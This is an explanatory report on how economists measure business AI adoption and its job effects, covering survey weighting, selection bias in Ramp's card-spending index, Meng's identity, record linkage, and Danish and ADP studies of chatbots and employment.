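In late 2025, the CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, asked American finance chiefs about AI. *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports 602 responses from the survey's panel and 132 from Duke alumni and members of business associations. More than a fifth of the responding firms had at least 500 employees, compared with under 1% of all American firms.

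To estimate effects on the whole economy, the researchers used two sets of weights. The first matches the sample to the Census Bureau's distribution of firms across 12 cells (four broad sectors by three size classes). The second weights each firm by its share of employment in 2024, because a percentage change at a large employer affects more jobs. Suppose a firm with 10 employees grows by 10% and one with 1,000 shrinks by 1%. The firms grow by 4.5% on average, but together they lose nine jobs, or 0.9% of their combined workforce.

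With 734 answers, the 12 cells average about 61 firms each, so the weights should be reasonably stable. But the cells are broad. The high-skill services sector groups schools and hospitals with software companies, and the weights can't correct for having too many of one or the other.

Many of the study's main results are unweighted, and Baslandze and colleagues say that these results describe the average firm in their sample. In the summary statistics, 58.5% of sampled firms had invested in AI in 2025. Only about half of those with fewer than 500 employees had done so, and such firms make up over 99% of all firms in the economy, so weighting by number of firms would give a rate closer to 50%. Even that may be too high, because half of the sampled firms had at least 118 employees, far more than a typical American firm has.

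ADP's monthly employment report draws on payroll records for more than 26 million workers, but larger employers, manufacturers and employers in the Northeast are overrepresented among its clients. Brynjolfsson reports that employers with fewer than 50 workers account for 32.4% of employment in ADP's data and 43.9% in the official count from unemployment insurance records. ADP therefore reweights its data to match official employment in each combination of industry, state and employer size. If size were the only difference, workers at those small employers would get a weight of about 1.35.

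This is post-stratification, which doesn't correct growth rates within a cell. Companies that outsource their payroll are probably more profitable than others, and ADP's clients grow faster than similar employers. If clients in one cell grow by 3% while all employers in the cell grow by 2%, multiplying the clients' employment by 1.35 in both years still gives 3% growth. ADP therefore adjusts the growth rates separately, by industry, state and size, to match the official count.

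ADP can do this only because the official count eventually shows how fast all employers grew. That count appears five or six months after each quarter ends, so estimates for the latest months depend on ADP's clients keeping their past growth advantage. If that advantage shrank in a recession, the correction would be too large until new data arrived. Without such a count for AI use, analysts can't measure how much faster a company's customers adopt AI than similar firms do.

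The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 840 firms that use AI, 120 in each of seven countries. The sample had about 30 firms for each combination of country, sector and size class (50 to 249 employees, or 250 or more). The OECD didn't weight the answers, and it cautions that results combining the two size classes lean toward large firms.

Weighting by firm size could have corrected that imbalance. The American figures used earlier imply that about 77% of AI-using firms with at least 50 employees have fewer than 250, so each medium-sized American firm should count about three times as much as each large one. But the company that ran the survey mainly contacted firms it thought likely to use AI. A manufacturer that advertises its AI products was presumably easier to find than one that quietly uses a chatbot for invoices, and the two may differ in how much they spend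 on AI or how it affects their workers. Weighting by size would not add the harder-to-find firms to the sample.

The survey also can't provide an adoption rate, since every firm in it uses AI. The OECD argues that comparisons between countries are safer, because the survey company found firms in much the same way everywhere. That is reasonable if AI users were equally easy to identify in each country. But with 120 firms per country, a share near 50% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so two countries would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

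## Card-spending data and the selection that remains after reweighting

Payment records avoid disputes over question wording, but they cover only the payment company's own customers, who may use AI more than other firms of the same size and sector. In the best-known example, the Ramp AI Index, 55.9% of sampled businesses paid for AI in September (Ramp, 2026). That is 31 percentage points above the 24.6% of firms that Kent Applied reports as using AI in the BTOS round covering September 21 to October 4. Kent Applied's figures for the months to May agree with the range of 17% to 20% that the U.S. Census Bureau reported.

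### From a receipt to an adoption rate

Ramp provides corporate cards and software for paying bills. Its customers upload receipts and invoices, and Ramp's models extract the text of each line and look for AI products by seller and description. A business counts as an adopter in any month when it pays for AI by card, invoice or bank transfer. Other models use data on revenue and employees to assign the business to a sector and to one of three size classes, but the published methodology doesn't define the size classes.

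The sample has grown from over 30,000 businesses in the spring of 2025 to more than 85,000. If it were a random sample, its standard error would be less than 0.2 percentage points. The rate was 46.6% in December 2025. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, put it at 56.8% for October 2026 in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

A firm counts as an adopter if it makes any payment for AI, however small. If one partner in a 40-person architecture firm charges a $20 chatbot subscription to the company card, the firm is an adopter, even if the partner never opens the chatbot. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that a payment does not establish active use. Most of the Chase business customers that paid for AI in July spent no more than $50 on it, according to the bank's *Small Business Pulse* (2026).

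Payment data also miss free tools, personal accounts and AI features inside other software. If all 40 people at the architecture firm used a free chatbot every day, Ramp would count the firm as a non-adopter. Chase's figures suggest that this omission is large. In its July survey of about 700 business owners, 83% said they used AI, including features built into other software. In the same month, about 16% of its small-business customers paid for AI with a Chase business card. Some other customers may have paid another way, and the survey included owners who don't bank with Chase, so free tools may not explain the whole difference.

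The rate can also change when Ramp revises its methods. According to Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025), the company updated its model after reporting a small fall in adoption for June 2025. The update captured more spending on new AI subscriptions and some API access, which lets a customer's own software call an AI model. Just as a survey needs stable questions, a payment series needs a fixed rule for recognizing AI purchases, or a recalculation of past months whenever the rule changes.

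### Ramp's case against the official rate

When Ramp (2025) launched the index, it argued that the government was vastly underreporting AI adoption. At the time, BTOS asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Kharazian objected that a software company would not know how to answer, and that the question ignored AI used in finance, sales and customer service.

The Census Bureau's own interviews supported this objection. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation for changing the question in November 2025. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't think of their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no, then turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

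Ramp was therefore right that the old question missed many users, but the new wording closed only about a fifth of the gap. In September 2025, Ramp's rate was 43.8% and the official rate was 10%, a difference of 34 points. The rewording added six or seven points to the official rate. Kharazian also wrote that the official rate had "refused to budge", but it had doubled from 4.6% at the start of 2024.

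Ramp calls it a "fair criticism" that its customers may be more likely than other firms to adopt AI, but replies that the index may still be too low because it omits free tools. This omission is a good reason to think more than 55.9% of Ramp's customers use AI. It is little evidence about firms that aren't customers, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Who Ramp's customers are

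In *How Ramp data works*, Ramp says its customers are varied, including construction firms, dentists' offices, schools and churches. Software start-ups make up less than 10% of active customers. But the company also says that its typical customer is larger than most American firms and that its customers are growing faster than the average business. Kharazian prefers to describe them as "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward businesses" that other firms will end up learning from.

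Others often omit this description when they quote the index. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic data service, added 14 of Ramp's series in 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that "more than half of all businesses" had paid for an AI product or service as of September, but Ramp's data support that claim only for businesses on Ramp. The titles of the series correctly refer to "Ramp Businesses". The post's caveats mention free tools and built-in features, but the post refers readers to the notes under the graphs for how well the index represents American firms.

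### How much reweighting can close

Ramp publishes separate rates by size and sector so that researchers can apply their own weights. In September, 50.0% of its small businesses, 62.5% of its medium-sized ones and 65.7% of its large ones paid for AI. Any weighted average of these rates must be at least 50.0%, so correcting for size closes at most 5.9 points of the 31-point gap, wherever Ramp divides the classes. The true correction is probably close to that maximum, because 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Ramp's small businesses may be larger than most small firms, but in BTOS, AI use differs little between firms with two employees and firms with 20.

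Sector matters more, but the index covers only seven sectors and leaves out professional services, one of Ramp's largest customer groups, so the published rates alone aren't enough to reweight the whole sample by sector. Comparing the two sources within sectors is still informative, because a difference in sector mix can't affect those comparisons.

| Sector | Ramp, September 2026 | BTOS | Date of BTOS rate |
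|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% | 39.7% | May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9% | May 2026 |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% | about 12% | Late 2025 |
| Retail trade | 49.9% | about 14% | May 2026 |
| Health care | 42.5% | 27.6% | September 2026 |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% | 8% | Late 2025 |

Ramp's sector mix doesn't explain the gap, because Ramp's rate is at least 15 points higher than the BTOS rate in every row of the table and about 40 points higher in information and finance. Some of the BTOS rates are old, but the national rate has risen only about five points since early May and seven since December, so growth can't account for most of these differences.

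If, as a generous guess, a fifth of Ramp's sample should move from information and finance to construction, where its rate is 43.2%, and to accommodation and food, correcting for sector would lower the overall rate by about eight points. Together with the correction for size, that would close about 14 points of the 31-point gap, leaving more than half of it. Ramp doesn't publish rates for combinations of size and sector, so nobody outside the company can check whether the two corrections overlap.

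Residual selection could explain part of the remainder, since firms that like new software may be more likely to use both Ramp and AI. ADP can correct its job-growth figures against an official count of employment, but Ramp has no official count of AI purchases to correct against.

### Payment records from a different set of customers

Chase's data offer a partial test, because they also record payments but come from customers of an ordinary bank. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua, 2026) covers 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts. Of these, 17.7% had paid for AI at least once by December 2025. The share was 26.1% among firms with employees and 15.3% among those without.

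Ramp's rate for that December was 46.6%, counting only firms that paid during the month. Chase's rate was 20 points lower, even though it counted any employer that had ever paid, which should have made its rate higher. Both rates come from payment records, so question wording can't explain the gap. Firm size explains some of it. If Ramp's small businesses were as far below its overall rate that December as in September 2026, their rate was about 41%, still 15 points above the rate for Chase's employers.

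The same contrast appears within the information sector. In July 2026, 34% of Chase's small-business customers in that sector paid for AI by card. Ramp's rate for the sector was 80% in August, although its customers there are probably larger.

Some of the difference must come from what each company can see. Chase misses purchases that its customers make through other banks. It also identifies AI purchases mainly by the seller's name on the transaction, while Ramp reads itemized receipts and can find an AI product listed among other items. But these limits on Chase's data would have to matter a great deal to explain the whole difference, so the comparison is good evidence that Ramp's customers buy AI more often than other firms do.

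Wheat and colleagues note that their overall rate of 17.7% is in line with the BTOS rate at the end of 2025. This agreement gives the official figure less support than it appears to, because roughly four-fifths of the firms behind the 17.7% have no employees, while BTOS covers only employers. The 17.7% also counts firms that have ever paid for AI, whereas BTOS counts those that used it in the past two weeks. Among firms with employees, the comparable group, the rate in Chase's data is about eight points above the official one.

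Chase's data also suggest that weighting by size and sector would miss other relevant characteristics, such as a firm's age. Firms founded in 2025 took about six months to reach 10% adoption, while firms founded in 2019 took 77 months, mainly because generative AI didn't exist in their early years. Revenue made little difference among employers. Those with revenue below $250,000 had an adoption rate of 27.6%, about two points higher than the rest. Ramp's sample could therefore match the economy's revenue distribution exactly and still include too many young or fast-growing firms.

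### Meng's identity

A sample of 85,000 firms sounds hard to beat. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows why size offers so little protection when firms select themselves. Let *O* be 1 for a firm in the sample and 0 for any other firm, and let *Y* be 1 for a firm that uses AI and 0 for one that doesn't. The sample's adoption rate minus the true rate equals the covariance of *O* and *Y* divided by *f*, the fraction of firms in the sample. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *O* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting these gives

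error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between being in the sample and using AI, and *σ* is the standard deviation of AI use, which is √(*R*(1 − *R*)) for a true adoption rate of *R*. The identity holds exactly for any sample, however researchers collected it.

Suppose the official rate of 24.6% is right and selection explains the entire gap. With 85,000 of about 6 million firms, *f* is 1.4% and the square root is 8.34. The standard deviation is 0.43. An error of 0.313 then requires a correlation of

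*ρ* = 0.313 / (8.34 × 0.43) = 0.087

A correlation of 0.09 between using AI and being a Ramp customer means that about 3.2% of AI-using firms are Ramp customers, compared with 0.8% of other firms. A correlation of this size would be almost negligible in most research, but in a simple random sample from 6 million firms, chance alone would typically produce one of only about 0.0004.

We can express the same error as the size of an equally accurate random sample. Setting the standard error of a simple random sample, *σ*/√*n*, equal to 0.313 gives *n* = (0.43/0.313)², or about two. If selection explains the whole gap, the estimate of the national rate from Ramp's 85,000 businesses is about as accurate as one from two firms drawn at random.

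| Share of the gap due to selection | Error | True rate of paying for AI | Correlation | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.3 points | 24.6% | 0.087 | 2 firms |
| Half | 15.7 points | 40.3% | 0.038 | 10 firms |
| A fifth | 6.3 points | 49.6% | 0.015 | 64 firms |

The last row shows roughly what we would see if the size mix were the only problem with Ramp's sample. A larger sample would help only if it also changed which kinds of businesses were in it. If Ramp signed up another 85,000 businesses that were just as likely to use AI, its rate would still be 55.9% and the error would be unchanged.

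Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The official survey may undercount users, and its question covers use rather than purchases. In the BTOS supplement, counting firms that used AI in either a business function or their workers' tasks would give a rate between 23% and 41%, instead of 18%. Ramp's rate that December was about 29 points above the official one, so a broader definition could explain between 5 and 23 of those points.

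### Sensitivity analysis

Analysts who can't measure selection can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If a firm that pays for AI is *k* times as likely to be a Ramp customer as one that doesn't, then a measured rate of *p* implies a true rate of *p*/(*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)), as with survey nonresponse.

The FRED Blog's claim that more than half of all businesses pay for AI is false if *k* is above 1.27. Ramp's customers are only 1.4% of firms, so the national rate depends almost entirely on the others. If the others pay for AI at a rate six points lower than Ramp's customers, the national rate is under 50%. Correcting for firm size alone could lower the estimate by almost that much.

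Ramp's claim that the official rate is too low is much more robust. For 24.6% to be the true rate of paying for AI, *k* would have to be 3.9. If differences in firm size account for a factor of 1.27, then among firms of similar size, those that pay for AI would still have to be about three times as likely as the rest to use Ramp. Selection that strong is possible for a product that appeals to companies that like new software, but it is much stronger than the selection by size that we can observe.

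The Chase data help to narrow the range. In December 2025, Ramp's estimated rate was 41% for small businesses and Chase's rate was 26.1% for employers, which implies a *k* of about 1.9. Applying that to the size-corrected rate of 50% for September 2026 gives a national rate of about 34%. This calculation incorrectly assumes that Chase's employers are typical of American employers and that its records are complete.

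If we assume instead that Chase's records missed a quarter of the employers that had paid for AI, the estimate rises to about 44%. If they missed none, but a fifth of the firms that had ever paid were no longer paying in December, it falls to about 28%. These adjustments are guesses, but all three estimates are below half and above the official rate. Payments omit free tools, so the share of firms using AI could be higher still, although some paying firms may hardly use what they buy.

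The same method can test a trend. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Ramp's rate rose by 9.3 points and the BTOS rate by about 6.5. If selection explained the whole gap between the two rates, *k* would have been about 4.0 in both months, so the rates are consistent with the same growth in the economy and no change in selection. Ramp's faster rise is therefore no evidence of additional growth in AI use that the BTOS missed, although this doesn't show that selection explains the whole gap.

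If Ramp shared a list of its customers, the Census Bureau could measure *k* directly, which sensitivity analysis can't do. BTOS samples about a fifth of employer firms, so the sample should include roughly 17,000 Ramp customers, and about 1,700 of them would answer in each 12-week cycle if they responded at the usual rate. If about 56% of them reported using AI, the gap would come mainly from who Ramp's customers are; if only about 25% did, it would come mainly from the difference between paying for AI and reporting its use. With 1,700 answers, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these explanations.

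## Linking AI surveys to business and worker registers

Matching Ramp's customers to their BTOS answers would be an example of record linkage. Unlike weighting, linkage gives researchers new facts about each firm or worker in the sample, and often about nonrespondents too.

### What registers add to a survey

A register supplies a firm's size, sector and age from official records, so researchers needn't rely on survey respondents for these details. It also covers the years before and after the survey, so they don't have to ask executives whether AI raised sales or cut jobs.

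Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, used Danish registers to compare survey respondents with all the firms the survey was meant to represent. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, surveyed private firms with at least five employees and received 2,326 answers in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024, response rates of 23% and 19%. The researchers estimated each firm's chance of responding from register data and used these estimates to weight the responses.

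| | Respondents | Respondents, weighted | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 90.5 | 38.2 | 36.3 |
| Average revenue (millions of kroner) | 375 | 146 | 135 |
| Average age of firm (years) | 24.0 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| Foreign-owned firms | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| Average share of staff in sales and services | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| Average share of staff in production | 20% | 20% | 17% |

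The weights remove 96% of the gap in firm size and slightly overcorrect for age. Only the register data show that they remove just a third of the gap in sales and service staff and none of the gap in production staff. If firms with many sales and service workers use AI less than others, the weighted adoption rate is still a little too high.

The registers also record traits that weights for size and sector don't account for. Firms with more university graduates in science and engineering were more likely to use machine learning and similar technologies, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. The workforce data are from 2022, before the surveys, so AI adopted since then can't explain the difference. But a firm that already used machine learning in 2022 may have hired its science and engineering graduates for that purpose.

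The Annual Business Survey study by McElheran and colleagues used linkage on a larger scale, though for the technology of 2017. The researchers linked 573,000 of the roughly 583,000 firms that answered to a Census Bureau database that follows nearly every American employer from its first employee to its closure. About 447,000 of the linked firms gave usable answers about AI, so the study lost far more firms to incomplete questionnaires than to failed links. These firms had 62 employees on average, or 21 after weighting by size, age and industry to represent over 4 million firms. The study's firm-weighted rate of AI use, which was under 6%, therefore depended on the database.

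In linked revenue records, AI users had grown faster than other firms. The comparison covered only firms that survived long enough to take the survey, so it left out any AI users that had failed. Among start-ups, 18.8% of those with venture capital used AI, compared with 5.9% of the rest, so venture funding is another trait that weighting by size and sector would not correct for.

### How to match the records

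Analysts first clean the names and addresses so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. They convert "Lakeside Dental, L.L.C." and "LAKESIDE DENTAL LLC" to the same text, shorten "Street" to "St", and use software to split each address into number, street, city and ZIP code. They also remove duplicates, since a company may have opened two accounts with the same supplier.

The next step is to match records exactly on a tax, business or personal number. This works best when the survey sample was drawn from the register, because each questionnaire then already carries the number. McElheran and colleagues linked 98% of respondents this way. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports the same rate for complete responses to a Danish survey of workers about chatbots. Exact matching can still fail if someone mistypes a number or a firm gets a new one after a reorganization.

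Private customer lists often lack official numbers, so analysts have to judge whether two similar records belong to the same firm. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method for this, called probabilistic matching. For each field, such as the name or ZIP code, it uses two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same firm.
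- *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different firms.

Each field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the match score if the two records agree on it, and log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative, if they disagree. Analysts estimate *m* and *u* from pairs checked by hand, or by fitting a statistical model to all the pairs.

Suppose a dentist's office on a payment company's list has the same name, ZIP code and sector as one in the register, but a different phone number.

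| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.001 | Agrees | 9.8 |
| ZIP code | 0.96 | 0.005 | Agrees | 7.6 |
| Sector | 0.80 | 0.10 | Agrees | 3.0 |
| Phone number | 0.70 | 0.0001 | Disagrees | −1.7 |
| Total | | | | 18.7 |

A score of 18.7 means that this pattern is 2^18.7, or more than 400,000, times as likely for two records of the same firm as for records of different firms. But the register may list 200,000 firms in the state, and only one of them can be the right one, so the odds that this pair is a true match are only about 2 to 1. If the phone numbers had also agreed, the score would have been 33.2 and the odds almost 50,000 to 1.

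Adding up the scores assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, which is often wrong. Two branches of a dental franchise can have different owners but share a name, a sector and a ZIP code, and the method would give the pair the same score of 18.7.

Analysts set two thresholds, linking pairs that score above the upper one, rejecting pairs below the lower one, and sending those in between to a person for review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given rates of false and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review. Comparing Ramp's 85,000 customers with 6 million employers would produce 510 billion pairs, so analysts usually compare only records that already share something, such as a ZIP code. If a firm's two records have different ZIP codes because it moved, they are never compared unless the analyst runs a second round using a different field.

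### When one tax number covers many workplaces

A survey answer about AI use can be matched to the right business but still be attached to the wrong group of workers. Suppose a retailer's distribution center starts using AI to plan deliveries and cuts 20 of its 200 jobs. If the retailer reports all 10,000 of its employees under one tax number, the linked record shows employment falling by 0.2% instead of 10%. Counting the whole retailer as an AI user would also classify the 9,800 employees at other sites as working where AI is used.

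The opposite problem arises when one company has several tax numbers. An executive may answer for the whole company, while the survey response is linked to only one subsidiary's payroll. If the company then moves 50 people from that subsidiary to another, the linked data show 50 lost jobs.

A good register records which workplaces and tax numbers belong to each firm, so researchers can choose the unit that fits the survey question. McElheran and colleagues assigned each firm with several locations to the industry where its payroll was largest. They used only single-location firms for most of their geographic estimates, because the survey doesn't show which locations of other firms used AI. Pulito and colleagues studied legal entities, so a Danish corporate group can appear as several firms. Humlum and Vestergaard avoided much of the problem by surveying workers and linking them to their own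 workplaces.

### Missed links and false links

Missed links can make a sample less representative. Young and small firms are often harder to match because they may trade under a name other than their legal one or may not be in the register yet.

Suppose a customer list contains 4,000 young firms, of which 30% use AI, and 6,000 older firms, of which 15% do, so the true rate on the list is 21%. If 60% of the young firms and 95% of the older ones match to the business register, the rate among matched firms is 19.4%. Analysts can correct this with match weights, which are one divided by a firm's chance of matching. Each matched young firm then counts 1.67 times and each matched older firm 1.05 times, which brings the estimate back to 21%.

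Match weights, like other weights, can't correct for a difference in match rates between AI users and non-users in the same group. If only half of the young AI users matched, while the overall match rate for young firms stayed at 60%, the weighted estimate would be 19%. Analysts can check for this when the customer list records AI use, by comparing the match rates of users and non-users.

False links usually make AI's effects look smaller. Suppose a share *q* of the links connect a survey answer to a random firm's employment record. Those records show average job growth whether or not the survey respondent uses AI, so they contribute nothing to the difference between users and non-users. The estimate is then

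estimated effect = (1 − *q*) × true effect

If junior employment at companies that use AI truly fell by 6% relative to those that don't, an analyst with false links in 10% of the data would find a fall of 5.4%. With 25% false links, the analyst would find 4.5%. This calculation assumes that the false links are random. If AI start-ups tend to get linked to older companies with similar names, for example, the older companies' slower growth would look like an effect of AI.

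Accepting pairs with the dentist's score of 18.7 would create a false link about one time in three, while rejecting them all would lose many true matches, perhaps mostly among young firms. Researchers can repeat the analysis with stricter and looser thresholds. If the estimated effect grows steadily as the threshold rises, false links were probably weakening it, although the change in which firms are included could also explain the increase.

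Researchers can also check the links by comparing a field that appears in both sources but was not used for matching. Humlum and Vestergaard compared the occupations that workers reported with those in the register and found that 87% agreed, ranging from 69% for marketing professionals to nearly all for teachers. They had matched on personal numbers, so most of the disagreements probably come from job changes or unclear job titles. After a probabilistic match, low agreement could also mean that some links are false.

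### Chatbots and the earnings of Danish workers

Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers to registers to study AI's effect on jobs. In late 2024, working with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. The registers record these workers' earnings, hours and occupations every month, and the study follows the workers until December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

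The registers showed that respondents were about three years older than workers in the population but similar in sex and earnings. To test for differences that registers don't record, the researchers randomly varied the prize for taking part. The response rate was 20% among workers offered the smallest prize and 23% among those offered the largest. If reluctant workers used chatbots less, the groups offered larger prizes should have reported less use.

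Most answers hardly differed between the groups, but 49% of respondents offered the smallest prize used chatbots at work, compared with about 47% of those offered the two largest. Based on these rounded figures, this would mean that only about a third of the extra respondents attracted by the larger prizes used chatbots at work. There was no such difference in the 2023 survey, so this one may be due to chance. The test also provides no evidence about the 77% who didn't give a complete answer even when offered the largest prize.

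Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. The registers showed that these workers had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. A researcher with only a single survey could not have seen this and might have concluded that chatbots raise pay.

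The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in non-users' earnings from the change in users' earnings. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. The confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2% for yearly averages and 3% for single months. The 1% limit that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported for Denmark in 2025 predates these estimates. False links can't explain the result, because the researchers matched on personal numbers. Wrong answers about chatbot use could also dilute an effect, but the results were near zero even for daily users.

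The survey sampled people who worked in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it missed anyone who had lost such a job and left the occupation by then. The researchers used the registers to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. These workers' hours changed by about the same amount whether or not their workplace encouraged chatbot use. The same was true of total hours at the workplaces, where the estimates again ruled out effects above 2%.

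Employment of early-career workers fell in several of the 11 occupations, but not noticeably more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The confidence intervals rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in these workers' share of employment. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, chatbot adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption explains at most a small fraction of the decline, although 0.14 points is almost a quarter of it.

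The one clear difference was in job moves. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means they had switched occupations more often. The method can therefore detect a change when there is one, but this result doesn't show whether chatbots helped people switch or whether people in new jobs turned to chatbots for help.

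### How much the Danish results rule out

An effect of less than 2% is small compared with predictions of mass unemployment, but may not be small compared with the time that chatbots save. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), American workers report saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours with generative AI. If Danish workers saved about as much and employers cut staff by the full amount, hours would fall by about 2%. The difference between workplaces that encourage chatbots and the rest would be smaller still, because 41% of workers had used them at work even where employers didn't promote them. The estimates for total hours therefore can't rule out that employers turned all of the saved time into job cuts.

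Meng and Chen also calculated a ratio of lost jobs to saved time for Denmark, assuming that only young workers lose jobs. The ratio is 0.34 to 0.36, so around a third of the saved time could have become lost jobs without contradicting the Danish results. The calculation also assumes, among other things, that workers who use chatbots only because they were encouraged save as much time as other users.

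The comparison also can't detect an effect that is the same for users and non-users. If firms without chatbots also stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer of them, the difference between the two groups would not change. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects in the national totals and found that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings. They also asked workers, and 99.5% of those who didn't use chatbots said the technology had not affected their pay.

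There are good reasons to expect similar effects in the United States. Danish workers use chatbots about as much as Americans do, and Danish employers can hire and fire cheaply. Most workers in the study also negotiate pay every year, so wages had time to adjust.

Other features make the results harder to generalize. Teachers and office clerks made up 48% of respondents in the 11 occupations, and collective agreements set teachers' pay. The confidence intervals for single occupations, such as software developers, are much wider than 2%. Unions are also far stronger than in the United States. On average, 58% of a firm's workers belong to a union in the register data of Pulito and colleagues. Most importantly, the outcome data end in December 2024, so they don't capture any effects of the more capable AI systems of the past two years.

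### Confidentiality and private data

Denmark makes linkage unusually easy. Every resident has a personal number and a digital mailbox, and Statistics Denmark can send out a survey, match the answers and replace the personal numbers with codes before researchers see the data. American researchers can use linked Census Bureau records only for approved projects through secure research centers. The bureau also checks every result before publication to make sure it doesn't reveal information about a particular firm. This protects respondents but adds delay, which matters because AI changes quickly.

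Linking private data is harder because each side may be barred from giving its records to the other. Brookings (2026) lists combining administrative and private-sector data among 15 persistent problems in producing economic statistics. One solution is to replace tax numbers with codes that both sides calculate using the same secret key. A third party can then match the codes without seeing the numbers. If the codes were calculated without a key, a computer could quickly recover an American employer's nine-digit tax number by trying all billion possibilities. The codes allow only exact matching, because one wrong digit in a tax number produces a completely different code.

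Asking for consent can make the sample unrepresentative again. Suppose Ramp asked its customers for permission to link their records, and 60% of those paying for AI agreed but only 40% of the others did. The share paying for AI would then be 66% among the linked firms, compared with 56% among all customers. Ramp could correct this error with weights, because it knows which of its customers pay for AI.

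Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reported in August that the US Labor Department had signed agreements with technology companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said that the companies would share data on how businesses use AI and that the department would publish its findings. A month earlier, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that two senators, one from each party, were pushing for better data.

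The agreements that Axios describes cover data sharing, which doesn't necessarily include linking the data to official registers. If each company supplies only totals, the department can't tell how many customers they have in common. Suppose 20% of firms pay OpenAI and 15% pay Google. The share paying at least one of them could be anywhere from 20% to 35%. With employers' tax numbers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could remove the duplicates and match the customers to its unemployment insurance records. It could then compare their size, industry and job growth with those of employers that pay neither company.

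## Estimating job effects from the records of one payroll company

Payroll records show who works for which employer each month, so they are one of the quickest ways to look for AI's effect on jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow young workers in occupations that AI could affect strongly. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data to June 2026. Their main result is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations is 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. But the sample covers only workers at ADP's clients, and a national survey shows a much smaller gap.

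### How the researchers built the sample

ADP handles payroll for roughly one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers kept only firms with payroll records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Within those firms, they counted full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings, between 3.5 and 5 million a month.

The rule about being present every month applies to firms, not workers. A 23-year-old hired in 2025 is in the sample if her employer was an ADP client throughout. A firm that opened in 2022, or closed in 2024, or moved to another payroll company is left out of every month. Economists call such a fixed set of firms a balanced panel. Without one, whenever ADP signed up a large employer, that employer's existing workers would look like new jobs.

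ADP assigns more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupations. The researchers sorted these occupations into five groups by their scores for exposure to language models. About 30% of the records have no job title. The researchers filled in the same worker's occupation from another month where possible and dropped the records they couldn't fill.

Filling in missing occupations makes the estimated fall in employment larger. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group was 12% below its November 2022 level with the filled-in occupations included, and 8% below without them. Weighting the firms would not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

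### What the 19% measures

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. It grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%

Almost half of the 21-point difference comes from growth in less exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs had stayed level, the same fall in exposed jobs would have produced a shortfall of 11%. The comparison also counts a person twice if they take a less exposed job instead of an exposed one. If each kind of job would otherwise have had 100 young workers and five of them switch in this way, the numbers become 95 and 105, a shortfall of 9.5%, although no young person is out of work.

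Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap between the two. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of jobs, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses.

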